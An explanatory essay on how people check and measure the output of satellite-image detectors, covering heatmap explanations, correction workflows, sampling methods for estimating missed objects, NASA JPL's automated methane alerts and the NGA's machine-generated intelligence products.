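Other kinds of explanation have increased trust more clearly. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe two studies. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether online reviews were fake. Highlighting words in a review increased their trust in the model's answers, even when the words were chosen at random. In the other, doctors who received detailed explanations of a suggested diagnosis relied on it too much. Both results support the critics, although neither study involved images.

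How a heatmap is drawn also affects whether it looks right. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) asked people whether heatmaps matched the objects in photographs. People were more willing to accept a heatmap that spilled over the object's edges than one that covered too little of the object. They were also more likely to accept heatmaps with few shades between the lowest and highest values.

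That preference could be a problem in satellite images. A heatmap that covers a ship and part of the quay may mean that the detector relies on the quay, or the heatmap may just be blurred, since a Grad-CAM cell can be larger than a lorry. An operator who sees only this heatmap can't tell which is true, and could easily accept it as a slightly blurred picture of a ship.

Defenders of heatmaps reply that heatmaps can reduce people's trust in a model that deserves less of it. Their best-known example is an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, which Alqaraawi and colleagues summarise. Ribeiro's team deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. Participants saw some of the classifier's predictions and said whether they trusted it. Their trust fell after they saw explanations that highlighted the snow.

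The experiment shows that people can recognise a false cue when it is obvious and somebody asks whether they trust the model, but not that they would catch individual errors. Everyone saw the explanations second, so there was no comparison group that looked at the same predictions twice without explanations.

The age experiment was less encouraging. Some participants noticed that the spurious heatmaps highlighted the wall behind the person, but their agreement with the network didn't fall significantly. Their task was to guess ages, not to judge the network. An analyst with a queue of candidate detections is in a similar position and may notice a strange heatmap without acting on it.

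Explanations can also lower people's trust too far. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Springer and Whittaker with software that judged the emotional tone of people's writing. The explanations showed that the software simply added up scores for individual words. The word scores were accurate, but users were disappointed that the software ignored context. Similarly, an analyst who learns that a ship detector looks for wakes might lose trust in it and start rejecting correct detections.

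### What developers can do with heatmaps

The defenders' case is stronger for the people who build detectors. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue for judging an explanation by what a particular person needs from it. The roles they distinguish include creators, who build a system; operators, who work with its output; executors, who make decisions based on that output; and examiners, who investigate the system. In their example of a military strike, the analysts are operators, the mission commander is the executor, and the members of a later tribunal are examiners.

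A heatmap may give the developer of a methane detector a useful idea about why the network keeps marking limestone as methane, even if it doesn't help an operator decide whether a particular streak is a leak. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that heatmaps could help operators too, but they don't test this.

Developers can look at many heatmaps together, as the researchers did when they discovered that a network relied on a watermark. They can also test their suspicions. If the heatmaps for false alarms often highlight the edges of quarries, a developer can add labelled quarries to the training data, retrain the network and count the false alarms on images it hasn't seen. If the heatmaps were misleading, the developer will have wasted some time but will see from the count that the change didn't work. An analyst who trusts a misleading heatmap, however, may report a leak that doesn't exist.

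Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help with debugging. The evidence for this is encouraging but limited. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe two further experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues with text classifiers. In one, people used explanations to choose which of two classifiers would work better on new data. In the other, they improved a classifier by removing words it shouldn't have relied on. Neither experiment had a comparison group without explanations, so people might have done as well by reading the classifier's mistakes.

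A satellite version of that test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give two groups of developers the same detector and the same list of its false alarms, but give heatmaps to only one group. Each group would spend a few days improving the detector, and the researchers would then compare the two versions on new scenes. If the heatmap group's version did better, analysts would see fewer false alarms or misses without having to interpret heatmaps themselves.

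## Correcting detections and estimating what was missed

Operators can often fix mistakes in a detector's output. Orbital Insight's *Introducing Results Annotation* (2021), a release note for commercial software that finds cars, trucks and ships in satellite images, announced a tool for removing false detections and adding missed objects. A different correction is needed when the detector has found a real ship but given it the wrong type, a bad outline or two boxes.

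| Correction | Example | Error it records | Work for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Delete a box around a rock | False alarm | Look inside the box and click |
| Relabel | Change "tug" to "fishing boat" | Right place, wrong type | Look closely, and know the types |
| Redraw | Extend a box that covers half the hull | Right ship, wrong outline | Trace the ship again |
| Merge | Join two boxes on one hull | Duplicate | Compare neighbouring boxes |
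| Add | Draw a box around an unmarked boat | Miss | Search the image, then draw |

*DISCount* (Perez, Maji and Sheldon, 2023) cites a study of everyday photographs in which people typically took 25.5 seconds to draw a box and 9.0 seconds to verify one. It also describes a project in which checking nearly 64,000 detections of bird roosts in weather radar images took 184 hours, or about 10 seconds each. None of these times includes searching for an object that has no box yet, which is usually the slowest part of adding a box.

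How an operator corrects a detection also affects the error count. If the operator deletes a badly placed box and draws a new one, the software may log a false alarm and a miss, although the detector did find the ship. If the operator drags the old box into place, the software may log nothing. Developers who want to count errors therefore need the original detections as well as the corrected ones.

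### How effort and attitudes affect corrections

People may choose the answer that takes less work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, not satellite images, and judged whether a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from each table was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves so that they could control the mistakes.

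The researchers varied three things at random. Some workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while others only had to reject it. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the workers could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

Workers who had to type in the correct figure rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% for the other workers, but the two groups were equally accurate after the researchers adjusted for the workers' age, attitudes and other characteristics. The paper's abstract mentions that the extra work made people accept more wrong suggestions, but not that it also made them accept more right ones.

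In satellite work, the effect would depend on which answer is easiest to give. The UN's methane analysts can delete all unmarked candidates with one click, so it is easiest to leave a doubtful one unmarked. If people behave as they did in the experiment, this design should lead analysts to reject too many real plumes rather than accept too many false ones, though nobody appears to have tested this. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting a suggestion doesn't create more work for the person who rejects it.

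Accuracy also varied with workers' attitudes to AI. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had completed a survey about AI and automation. Sceptics rejected more of the right figures than those who viewed AI favourably, but they accepted fewer of the wrong ones and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues call these attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, but they couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results.

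The scoring also favoured sceptics. Because four of the seven figures were wrong, someone who rejected everything would score 57%, and someone who accepted everything would score 43%. A tendency to reject could do more harm than good if a ship detector were right 95% of the time, but it would probably help with methane candidates, of which the UN's analysts verified only 9%.

The kind of mistake strongly affected how often workers caught it, but the bonus and the first three figures had no clear effect. Workers caught 82% of figures with typing errors and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the reporting rules, which workers had to understand to spot the error. Similarly, an operator who doesn't know that limestone can look like gas will accept some false plumes however hard they try.

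### When corrections become training data

Developers can add operators' corrections to the training data, including rocks wrongly marked as ships and boats the detector missed, and then retrain the detector. Operators then correct the retrained detector's next set of candidates. Orbital Insight promised to use customers' corrections only with their consent and after quality checks. Checking makes sense because a careless correction could affect every later result.

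Errors that nobody corrects may be the most damaging. If neither the detector nor the operator marks a small wooden boat, the training data will show that patch of the image as water. The next version of the detector will learn to ignore similar boats, and operators who rely on the boxes it draws will have even less reason to look for them.

The same labels can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a set of images contains 100 ships, and the detector marks 80 of them along with 10 other things. Its true recall is 80% and its precision is 89%. An operator reviews its boxes, wrongly accepts 4 of the 10 false ones and adds only 5 of the 20 missed ships. The corrected labels now show 89 "ships":

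- 80 real ships that the detector marked
- 4 false detections that the operator accepted
- 5 missed ships that the operator added

Against these labels, 84 of the detector's 90 boxes are correct, for a precision of 93%. The detector also appears to have found 84 of 89 ships, for a recall of 94%. Recall has risen by 14 percentage points without any change to the detector, because the labels omit 15 ships it missed and count 4 of its false alarms as ships. A new version trained on similar labels will probably repeat these mistakes, and a test that uses such labels won't count them as errors.

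A second reviewer may not catch errors that come from automated suggestions. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate label quality if they all started from the same suggestions. They also cite earlier research in which people who corrected suggestions made more systematic errors than people who labelled from scratch. A detector trained on those labels can learn the systematic errors, whereas random errors tend to cancel out over many examples.

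A fair test needs labels from people who haven't seen the detector's output, on images that developers keep out of the training data. Labeling this way is slower than correcting the detector's boxes, so the test set will usually be small. Developers can still train the detector on corrected labels, as long as they don't also use them to measure its recall.

### Why checking every candidate doesn't reveal the misses

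Suppose a detector searches 10,000 tiles, each containing at most one object, and flags 400 of them. If analysts confirm an object in 120 of the flagged tiles, precision is 120 out of 400, or 30%.

Even a perfect review of the 400 candidates can't determine recall, because recall also depends on how many objects are in the other 9,600 tiles. If those tiles are empty, recall is 100%. If 1,080 of them contain an object, it is 10%. The analysts would see the same 400 candidates in both cases.

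The analysts therefore have to look at some unflagged tiles. They choose 480 at random and find an object in 2 of them.

1. The sample contains one in 20 of the unflagged tiles, so each sampled tile represents 20.
2. Two objects in the sample imply about 40 misses in all.
3. The total is therefore about 160 objects, 120 flagged and 40 missed.
4. Recall is 120 out of 160, or 75%.

This estimate is very rough because it depends on only two objects. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the sample, runs from about 5 misses to about 144. Recall could therefore be anywhere from roughly 45% to 96%, even though the analysts checked more unflagged tiles than candidates.

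A larger sample narrows the range slowly. If the analysts checked 1,920 tiles and found 8 objects, the estimated recall would still be 75%, with a range of roughly 60% to 87%. Even if they checked 480 tiles and found nothing, the result would be compatible with up to about 60 misses, or a recall as low as 67%.

The sample has to be random. Analysts who notice missed objects while checking candidates, as the UN's methane analysts do, can show that the detector misses some objects but can't calculate how many, because they will mostly have looked near the candidates and other missed objects may be elsewhere.

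Mistakes in checking the sample can also change the estimates substantially. If the analysts notice only 70% of the objects in unflagged tiles, the two they found imply about 57 misses instead of 40, and recall falls to 68%. If one of the two was a rock, there are only about 20 misses, and recall rises to 86%. It is therefore worth having several people check every object found in the sample. Mixing flagged and unflagged tiles, with the boxes hidden, would also keep analysts from assuming that an unflagged tile is empty.

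### Sampling where misses are likely

People who map forest loss have the same problem, because cleared land may be a tiny part of the map. Olofsson, Foody and colleagues (2014), in *Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change*, recommended stratified random sampling, and *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026) still describes it as a good general-purpose design. Mapmakers divide the area into parts called strata, such as "mapped as cleared" and "mapped as forest". They check a random sample of points in each stratum and weight the results by the stratum's size. Olofsson (2025), in *Accuracy and Area Estimation*, gives the formula:

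$$\hat{\mu}=\sum_i W_i\,\hat{\mu}_i$$

Here *W<sub>i</sub>* is a stratum's share of the total area, and *μ̂<sub>i</sub>* is the share of its sampled points that are cleared. The result, *μ̂*, is the estimated share of the total area that is cleared.

Suppose a map covers 10,000 square kilometres and shows 200 as cleared and 9,800 as forest. Analysts check 200 points in each stratum and find that 170 (85%) of those mapped as cleared really are cleared, as is 1 (0.5%) of those mapped as forest. The estimated cleared share of the map is 0.02 × 0.85 + 0.98 × 0.005 = 0.0219, or 219 square kilometres. A simple random sample of 400 points would probably have included only about eight from the land mapped as cleared, too few to estimate precision.

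Analysts can also correct the map's total directly. Subtracting the 30 square kilometres that are really forest from the 200 mapped as cleared, then adding the 49 that the map missed, gives 219. (Olofsson's chapter swaps the symbols for the two kinds of error here, but states the rule correctly in words.) The map correctly identified 170 of the 219 square kilometres, so its recall is 78%.

The 49 square kilometres come from a single point. The estimate would have been 170 square kilometres if the analysts had found no cleared points in the forest stratum, and 268 if they had found two. *Mitigating the effects of omission errors on area and area change estimates* (Olofsson, Arévalo and colleagues, 2020) deals with this problem. A country that seeks payment for reducing deforestation may go unpaid if a few missed clearings make its estimates too uncertain to prove the reduction.

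Missed clearings are often next to mapped ones, so one remedy is to put a buffer around the mapped clearings and treat it as a separate stratum. If the buffer covers 400 square kilometres and analysts check 100 points in it, each missed clearing they find adds only 4 square kilometres to the estimate. *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation* (2026) used such a buffer around mapped tree crops, and people labelled the sampled points on very sharp satellite images.

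The buffer works only if it contains most of the misses. In this example, the other 100 points represent the remaining 9,400 square kilometres of forest, so a missed clearing found at one of them would add 94 square kilometres to the estimate, nearly twice as much as before. A buffer would also help little with a ship detector that misses lone boats on the open sea.

For such a detector, the scores may be a better basis for the strata. Suppose 32 of the 40 missed objects in the earlier example are in the 960 tiles that scored just below the threshold. Analysts could split their 480 checks equally between those tiles and the other 8,640. Their estimate would be about as precise as one from 960 tiles chosen purely at random, with half as many checks. But each object they found in the 8,640 lower-scoring tiles would count as 36 misses, so this approach also depends on the detector giving most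 missed objects fairly high scores.

All these estimates depend on the analysts' labels being more accurate than the map. Olofsson requires analysts to use either better images than those used to make the map or a more accurate way of labelling the same images.

### Letting the detector choose the sample

Sometimes people need a total more than a list of every object. Relief agencies may want to know how many buildings a tsunami has damaged in each district before anyone has time to check them all. Perez and colleagues designed DISCount for this purpose. The detector counts the objects in every tile, and people check a sample that favours tiles with high counts:

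$$\hat{F}=G\times\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{f(s_i)}{g(s_i)}$$

Analysts can correct a detector's total count over all tiles by sampling some tiles and having a person count the objects in each one. A tile's chance of selection in each draw is proportional to its detector count, so a tile with 50 detections is five times as likely to be drawn as one with 10. For each draw, analysts divide the person's count, taken as the true count, by the detector's count. They then average these ratios and multiply the detector's total by that average.

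A detector might count 50, 30 and 20 damaged buildings in three tiles, for a total of 100, when the true counts are 40, 33 and 10. The ratios of true to detected buildings are then 0.8, 1.1 and 0.5. An analyst picks one tile to check, with chances of 50%, 30% and 20% in proportion to the detector's counts, and multiplies the detector's total by that tile's ratio. A single draw could therefore give an estimate of 80, 110 or 50. The average over many draws is 100 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 83, the true total, so the estimator is unbiased. The ratios vary little if the detector's errors are consistent. If it always counted twice as many buildings as there are, checking one tile would give a perfect estimate.

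Perez and colleagues tested the method on 113 satellite images taken around the 2018 tsunami in Palu, Indonesia, which contained 31,394 labelled buildings. The detector had won a competition for assessing building damage, but its count of damaged buildings was off by about 136%. An undercount can't exceed 100%, so the detector must have counted more than twice as many damaged buildings as there were. The researchers also tested the method on bird roosts in weather radar, where the detector's count was off by about 149%.

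In both tests, DISCount needed about a third as many checks as simple random sampling to bring the average error down to 20%. Perez and colleagues report a larger reduction in labour, by a factor of 9 for birds and 12 for buildings. They assume that people using DISCount only verify the detector's boxes, at 9.0 seconds each, while people using simple random sampling spend 34.5 seconds drawing and verifying each box.

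That assumption is doubtful if the detector misses objects. The formula needs the true count for each sampled tile, so someone has to search the tile for damaged buildings the detector missed as well as check the ones it marked. Checking only the marked buildings gives another estimate of precision, not the number of damaged buildings. The threefold saving is therefore the safer figure. The bird test couldn't reveal this problem because its "true" counts came from detections that people had screened and corrected, so a roost the detector missed could be missing from the true count too.

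DISCount also fails if the detector counts nothing in a tile that contains objects, because the tile then has no chance of selection. Adding a small amount to every count solves this in theory but makes the estimates erratic. Suppose the detector's total is 1,000, and it misses all five damaged buildings in one tile, so that the tile's count is only the added 0.1. The tile has a one-in-10,000 chance of selection in each draw. If a sample of 100 includes it once and the other 99 ratios are all 1, the estimate jumps from 1,000 to 1,490. With a few tiles like this, most samples will give an estimate that is slightly too low, and a few will give one that is far too high.

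The confidence intervals have the same weakness. Their width depends on how much the ratios in the sample vary, so they are too narrow when the sample includes none of the badly undercounted tiles. In the bird test, intervals that should have contained the true count 95% of the time did so at most about 80% of the time. Perez and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals are too narrow and that the method needs a good detector.

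The method can estimate damage in several regions from one sample, which suits agencies that need figures for towns as well as provinces. But a region where the detector finds little damage will get few checks, and a region with no checks gets an estimate of zero. An agency should treat that zero as missing data, especially if the detector often misses the kind of housing found there.

### Two surveys of the same ruins

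Archaeologists have compared a detector with people who searched the same land. On GeoPACHA, an online platform, trained teams look through satellite and historical aerial images for archaeological sites in the Andes. The teams found something in only about 5% of the grid squares they examined, so they spent most of their time looking at empty land, which makes it easy to lose concentration.

The project's researchers also trained a network to recognise ruined buildings, using just 298 image squares that contained them. They ran it on about 3,000 square kilometres of southern Peru that the surveyors had also covered. Neither search used the other's results. People then reviewed the places where the two disagreed.

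| | Network found it | Network missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyors found it | 453 | 289 |
| Surveyors missed it | 315 | Unknown |

Excluding 102 sites that weren't visible in the network's images, the two searches found 1,057 sites between them. The surveyors found 742 (70%) and the network found 768 (73%). (The published total for the network is 766, but its parts add up to 768.) The network was much less precise, with 716 false alarms, many of them modern buildings. The researchers think that fewer than 1% of the surveyors' sites are wrong, although nobody has visited the sites to check.

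People reviewed 1,031 places that only the network had marked. About one in three, 315 in all, were real sites, and they increased the surveyors' total by 42%. This is a good result for a network trained on so few examples, and it shows that when sites are rare, even trained people miss many of them.

The researchers' figures suggest that more visible sites escaped both searches than the very few they expected. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026), an audit of rooftop solar registers, describes the standard check, capture–recapture, which uses the overlap between two independent counts to estimate how many objects both missed. The network found 453 of the surveyors' 742 sites, or 61%. If it found the same share of all visible sites, its 768 finds imply a total of about 1,258. Both searches would then have missed about 200 sites, and the surveyors' recall would be 59% instead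 of 70%.

The true number could be higher still, because faint or half-buried ruins are hard for people and networks to detect. It could also be lower if some of the 315 extra sites aren't archaeological. Many sites in the area are herders' settlements that mix ruins with buildings still in use, so the reviewers had to make some difficult judgments.

The researchers suggest using a network to rule out areas that probably contain nothing, so that surveyors can concentrate on the rest. Surveyors who looked only where this version of the network had marked something would have missed 289 of their 742 sites, or 39%. A lower threshold would miss fewer sites but leave more land to search. The researchers also suggest using the network to check the surveyors' work, which would keep those 289 sites and add the 315 that the surveyors had missed.

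They also plan to retrain the network on GeoPACHA's records, which contain more than 36,000 sites. That should improve it considerably, but the network may also learn to miss the kinds of ruin that surveyors miss. The two searches would then overlap more, and a capture–recapture estimate of the number of missed sites would fall even if those sites were still undiscovered.

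## Releasing detections without checking each one

People can estimate how often a detector is wrong by checking a random sample of its detections, so an organisation can release detections that nobody has checked individually. Google does this with Open Buildings, which contains 1.8 billion building outlines, too many for any team to inspect one by one.

If analysts don't review each detection, false ones have to be filtered out in other ways. Developers can narrow the task, for example from all methane plumes to large ones, and raise the threshold so that the system releases only the strongest candidates. They can also add an automatic test based on evidence the detector didn't use. Afterwards, people still need to check random samples of both the released detections and the images with no detections to see whether the system works as well as expected.

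A strict threshold isn't enough by itself, because plumes are rare. Even at a threshold of 0.98, many of the UN's MARS-S2L alerts would be false. Růžička and colleagues, mostly at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, have built an automatic methane system that adds a second test. In the first three months of 2026, it searched 7,976 scenes from the EMIT instrument and found 43 large plumes. False alarms on 1% of those scenes would have added about 80 wrong alerts. The system raised one to three false alerts, depending on whether two doubtful cases are counted as false.

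### Testing for the gas

The system starts with the five networks that the UN uses, which outline possible plumes on a gas-enhancement map. Many of these are false alarms, so a second step examines the light inside each outline. This step extends a method that Xiang and colleagues published in 2025 for checking plumes that people had found.

1. Pick 40 points inside the outline, each with the pixels around it.
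2. Pair each point with one outside the plume that looks the same at wavelengths methane doesn't absorb. The two points probably show the same kind of ground.
3. Divide the light inside by the light outside at each wavelength. The combined ratio estimates how much light the plume lets through.
4. Between 2,100 and 2,440 nanometres, where methane absorbs strongly, compare this ratio with the curve that methane should produce.

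In simplified form, the curve is

$$T(\lambda)\approx P(\lambda)\,e^{-\alpha\,k(\lambda)}$$

Here *T* is the ratio at wavelength *λ*, *k* is how strongly methane absorbs at that wavelength, and *α* is the amount of extra methane along the light's path. *P* is a smooth curve that allows for any remaining difference in the ground. The software adjusts *P* and *α* to get the best fit. The spectral-fit score is the mean absolute error of that fit, so a low score means a good match.

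If a point inside the outline has a brightness of 47 at one wavelength and the paired point outside has 50, the ratio is 0.94, so 6% of the light is missing. If the ground inside is just darker, the ratio will be about 0.94 at neighbouring wavelengths too, and *P* can account for the whole difference. Methane absorbs some wavelengths much more than others close by, so it would make the ratio dip and recover in a known pattern. A convincing plume needs a large *α* as well as a low score, because ground without gas can also fit the curve if *α* is close to zero.

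The spectral-fit test checks whether there is methane in this place, which is what matters to the analyst. It can't explain the network's decision, since the score would be the same if a person had drawn the outline or if the network had marked the streak because of a nearby road. A streak of limestone and a streak of methane could have identical heatmaps, but they should have different spectral-fit scores.

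The test isn't fully independent of the detector, since the enhancement map also relies on methane's absorption and comes from the same measurement, so an instrument fault could affect both. The test adds evidence by comparing the plume with matching ground nearby instead of the scene average, and by checking the shape of the absorption instead of a single total.

To choose a cut-off for automatic alerts, Růžička and colleagues scored candidates in 3,175 EMIT scenes. Some scenes came from the days of the 21 largest leaks in a UN dataset, and the rest from 22 days with no known leaks. Among candidates larger than 25 pixels, all those scoring below 0.3 overlapped a known plume, while those scoring between 0.3 and 0.5 were a mix of real plumes and false alarms. The team therefore set the cut-off at 0.3. Because they chose it using these scenes, its perfect result on them isn't a fair test.

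The score is also useful when people do check candidates. If analysts checked 1,000 candidates ranked by spectral fit, they would find 71% more plumes than if the candidates were ranked by the network's confidence.

### Three months of alerts

The JPL team started its Daily Methane Digest on 1 January 2026. The software processes each day's EMIT scenes and sends candidates that score below 0.3 to analysts, who recorded these results:

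| Month | Scenes | Correct alerts | Incorrect | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2,240 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| February | 4,100 | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| March | 1,636 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7,976 | 43 | 1 | 2 |

Analysts judged 43 of the 46 alerts (93%) correct and one false. They left two undecided, one of which may have been the thin tail of a plume, separated from its source. This is a very good result, but 46 alerts are too few to establish that the error rate is low. Even if both undecided alerts were real, the long-run share of false alerts could be as high as about 12%. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 5%, analysts would need 59 correct alerts in a row, or nearly four months of output.

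Correct alerts from the digest go through the mission's normal review before publication. One analyst outlines plumes, a second compares them with other dates and the background, and a third makes the final decision. Růžička and colleagues call their system "Reviewer 0". They argue that people had to verify its alerts only to measure its performance, and that it could now run without this verification.

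Its main advantage is speed. Analysts sometimes didn't see a scene until more than a month after EMIT recorded it, while the digest can flag a leak almost as soon as the data get from the International Space Station to NASA's archive, which can take from 12 hours to more than a week. EMIT recorded one very large leak on 21 February, and the system detected it on 24 February. The team alerted the UN and Carbon Mapper, which scheduled an observation by the Tanager-1 satellite for 27 February, but that observation showed no plume.

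The paper's conclusion cites the empty image six days later as confirmation that the leak had stopped. That is reasonable, but the leak could also have been intermittent, and the image can't confirm that the original detection was real.

Checking the alerts takes little time. Analysts needed about 26 minutes to verify and outline a plume and about 10 minutes to reject a false alarm. With roughly one alert every two days, checking them averages 13 minutes a day. Searching every scene by eye would take about 54 minutes a day, not including the time to outline plumes.

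Růžička and colleagues also consider EAGLE-VSWIR, a planned NASA mission with more than 35 times EMIT's coverage. They estimate that finding plumes by hand would take at least five full-time analysts. But if the number of alerts also grew 35-fold, one analyst could check them all in about seven and a half hours a day. The workload is therefore a stronger reason to automate the search than to drop the final check. Delay is a better reason to drop the check, because gas keeps escaping while an alert waits for an analyst to start work.

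### What the strict cut-off leaves out

The digest misses many smaller plumes. Its designers accept this because large leaks are the most urgent to find. The minimum plume size used in their tests, 25 pixels, covers nine hectares. Even a plume that large can fail the spectral test if the gas is too thin to leave a clear pattern.

UN analysts verified about one detected plume for every eight EMIT scenes, while the digest found one for every 185. The two sets of scenes may differ in how often they contain leaks, so this comparison doesn't measure recall, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that people still have to find most plumes themselves.

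If the digest ever replaced the analysts' own search, somebody would still have to sample scenes without alerts to measure what it misses.

### The 157 missing plumes

Růžička and colleagues also ran the system on about 46,000 EMIT scenes from 2024 and 2025, leaving out the cloudiest. It produced 646 candidates that scored below 0.3. The first reviewer in the normal process had already outlined 399 of them, and the other 247 were new.

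| Outcome | Already outlined | New |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted as a plume | 366 | 157 |
| Waiting for review or undecided | 8 | 53 |
| Rejected | 25 | 37 |
| Total | 399 | 247 |

The team concludes from the 157 new plumes that existing reviews may have missed at least 25% of large plumes. The paper doesn't show the calculation, but 157 is 24% of all 646 candidates and 30% of the 523 accepted ones. The claim is therefore roughly right if all 157 are real and "large plumes" means those the system can identify with high confidence. The calculation leaves out large plumes that both the system and the reviewers missed.

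The standard of proof was lower for the 157 new plumes than for the 366, which had passed the full review. The study's own team confirmed the new plumes by inspecting them, and doesn't report sending them to the three reviewers or having anyone judge them without knowing that the system had flagged them.

In the normal process, later reviewers rejected 25 of the 391 outlines they had finished checking, or 6%. If they also rejected 6% of the 157 new plumes, the share of missed plumes would fall from 30% to 29%. The new plumes are probably harder to judge, though, because the team rejected or couldn't decide on 90 of the 247 new candidates. If the later reviewers rejected half of the 157, the share would fall to 18%, which is still high.

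Růžička and colleagues suggest that a good spectral fit could settle some uncertain cases, especially where no equipment is visible on the ground. That makes sense for a plume that a person found first. But the system selected all 247 new candidates because they fitted well, so using the fit to confirm them would count the same evidence twice.

The system also looks less accurate in the archive search than in the digest. People had accepted 81% of the 646 candidates and rejected 10%, leaving the rest unresolved. They often rejected a candidate only because the evidence was too weak to publish, such as when a streak lay in a wilderness with no visible infrastructure. Even so, the abstract's "negligible false positives" describes the digest better than the archive search, and some of the digest's 43 correct alerts may still fail the later reviews.

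### Caution, bias or oversight

The paper's abstract attributes the missed plumes to confirmation bias and ambiguous visual cues, while its introduction attributes them to the "built-in conservatism" of the review.

The process puts avoiding false positives first and requires three people to agree, so by design it will lose some real plumes. But the need for agreement can explain only the 25 candidates that the later reviewers rejected. The first reviewer never outlined the 157, so the others could not have rejected them. Caution could still have contributed to the 157 if the first reviewer noticed faint streaks and left them out because they seemed unlikely to pass.

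A reviewer with confirmation bias would outline a streak beside a gas plant but ignore an equally strong one in empty country. Růžička and colleagues think this happens but acknowledge that nobody has measured how much. Their explanations for particular regions mainly concern problems with the images instead. In and around South East Asia, clouds and noise make plumes difficult to see, and in Australia, quarries and mines cause so many false alarms that a reviewer may dismiss a real plume. Haste may also matter, since the analysts spend an average of about 37 seconds searching each scene.

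The published counts can't separate these causes, because they don't show whether the first reviewer dismissed a streak or never noticed it. Researchers could find out by recording which parts of each scene reviewers looked at and by showing them the same streak with and without a gas plant beside it.

### Why other gases still need reviewers

The same system found 78 ammonia plumes, 219 nitrogen dioxide plumes and 51 carbon monoxide plumes in about 7,200 scenes. Earlier work with similar instruments had found ammonia in only about three places and nitrogen dioxide in two. But people still had to separate the system's plumes from its false alarms.

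Ammonia, nitrogen dioxide and carbon monoxide leave weaker or less distinctive patterns in the light than methane does. For ammonia, the networks' confidence ranked candidates better than any of the spectral-fit scores. For nitrogen dioxide, real plumes and false alarms overlapped on both measures, possibly because the plumes are more spread out than the methane plumes in the networks' training data. The spectral fit was more useful for carbon monoxide, but not good enough to replace reviewers.

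Ammonia also absorbs some of the same wavelengths as methane. In 13 scenes, an apparent ammonia plume lay over a known methane plume. Růžička and colleagues recalculated the ammonia maps without the shared wavelengths and discarded five of the 13 ammonia detections. The other eight ammonia plumes remained clearly visible, so those sites were probably releasing both gases. Future instruments with finer spectral detail may make such cases easier to automate.

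### Intelligence products that nobody has handled

Spectral signatures don't distinguish military vehicles and ships from civilian ones. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US military and intelligence services, nevertheless circulates some products without human handling. Its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced this in June 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*.

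These products carry a standard label, "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Whitworth said the label was meant to make readers, up to the president, aware of the risk so that they could ask further questions. Software fills in each product's label, which includes a table showing whether a machine analysed the image, sent out the product, or both.

The label has separate entries for analysis and distribution, which matters because software may distribute a report that an analyst wrote or may write the report as well. Whitworth described the labelled products as "100 percent machine-generated", which doesn't quite fit a label with separate entries. NGA declined to release the label's full text or a picture of it, so it is unclear how many of these products contain analysis that no person has seen.

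Automatic analysis was in use before 2025. In the *Whitworth transcript* (2024), the director told reporters that computer vision makes detections and sometimes produces "automatic findings and text".

He also said in 2025 that a person may need to double-check the output in targeting, warning and navigation safety. These are large exceptions. Two weeks earlier, Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, had described "warning, targeting, and safety" as what the agency does. If people check all the output in those areas, machines work alone only on less important products. If "may" means that people check some of the output, readers would need to know which parts.

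As Whitworth described it, the label shows how a product was made. Readers would also need to know how often similar products have been wrong, and he didn't mention an error rate.

### More detections than people can check

NGA's models produce millions of detections a day, according to Whitworth, and the agency uses more AI to sift through them. Checking one million of them at 10 seconds each would take nearly 350 people a full workday.

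Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, described the usual sequence in June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. Computer vision runs first and helps analysts choose which images to look at. Analysts then work out what the detections mean, and their observations go back into the AI systems. This is faster than starting from raw images, but if the software misses the only important object in an image, an analyst may never open that image.

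NGA also buys detections from companies through its Luno contracts, which cover unclassified analysis of commercial data. Thirteen companies work under the $200 million Luno B contract. The agency's commercial chief said in Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA’s Commercial Chief Says* that 85 to 90 percent of the Luno work awarded by May 2026 involved some form of AI. This figure does not measure how much of the work goes unchecked.

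Under one NGA award, Maxar is to detect aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars at sites around the world and deliver the results within hours, according to *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* (Taylor, 2025). A separate company, Enabled Intelligence, helps validate the models. Under another award, Planet received a $13 million contract, followed by a $22 million option, to detect events at sea. These include transfers between ships and the activity of "dark" fleets, which try to hide their movements, according to Defense Daily.

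### Accrediting the model

NGA has publicly addressed the problem of trust mainly by accrediting models. In September 2024 it launched a pilot called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models, which evaluates how a programme develops and tests its models (NGA, 2024). DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) reported that the pilot would cover traditional computer vision and generative AI. Whitworth linked it to positive identification, the military requirement to be sure what a target is, and warned that a mistake could force the country to apologise.

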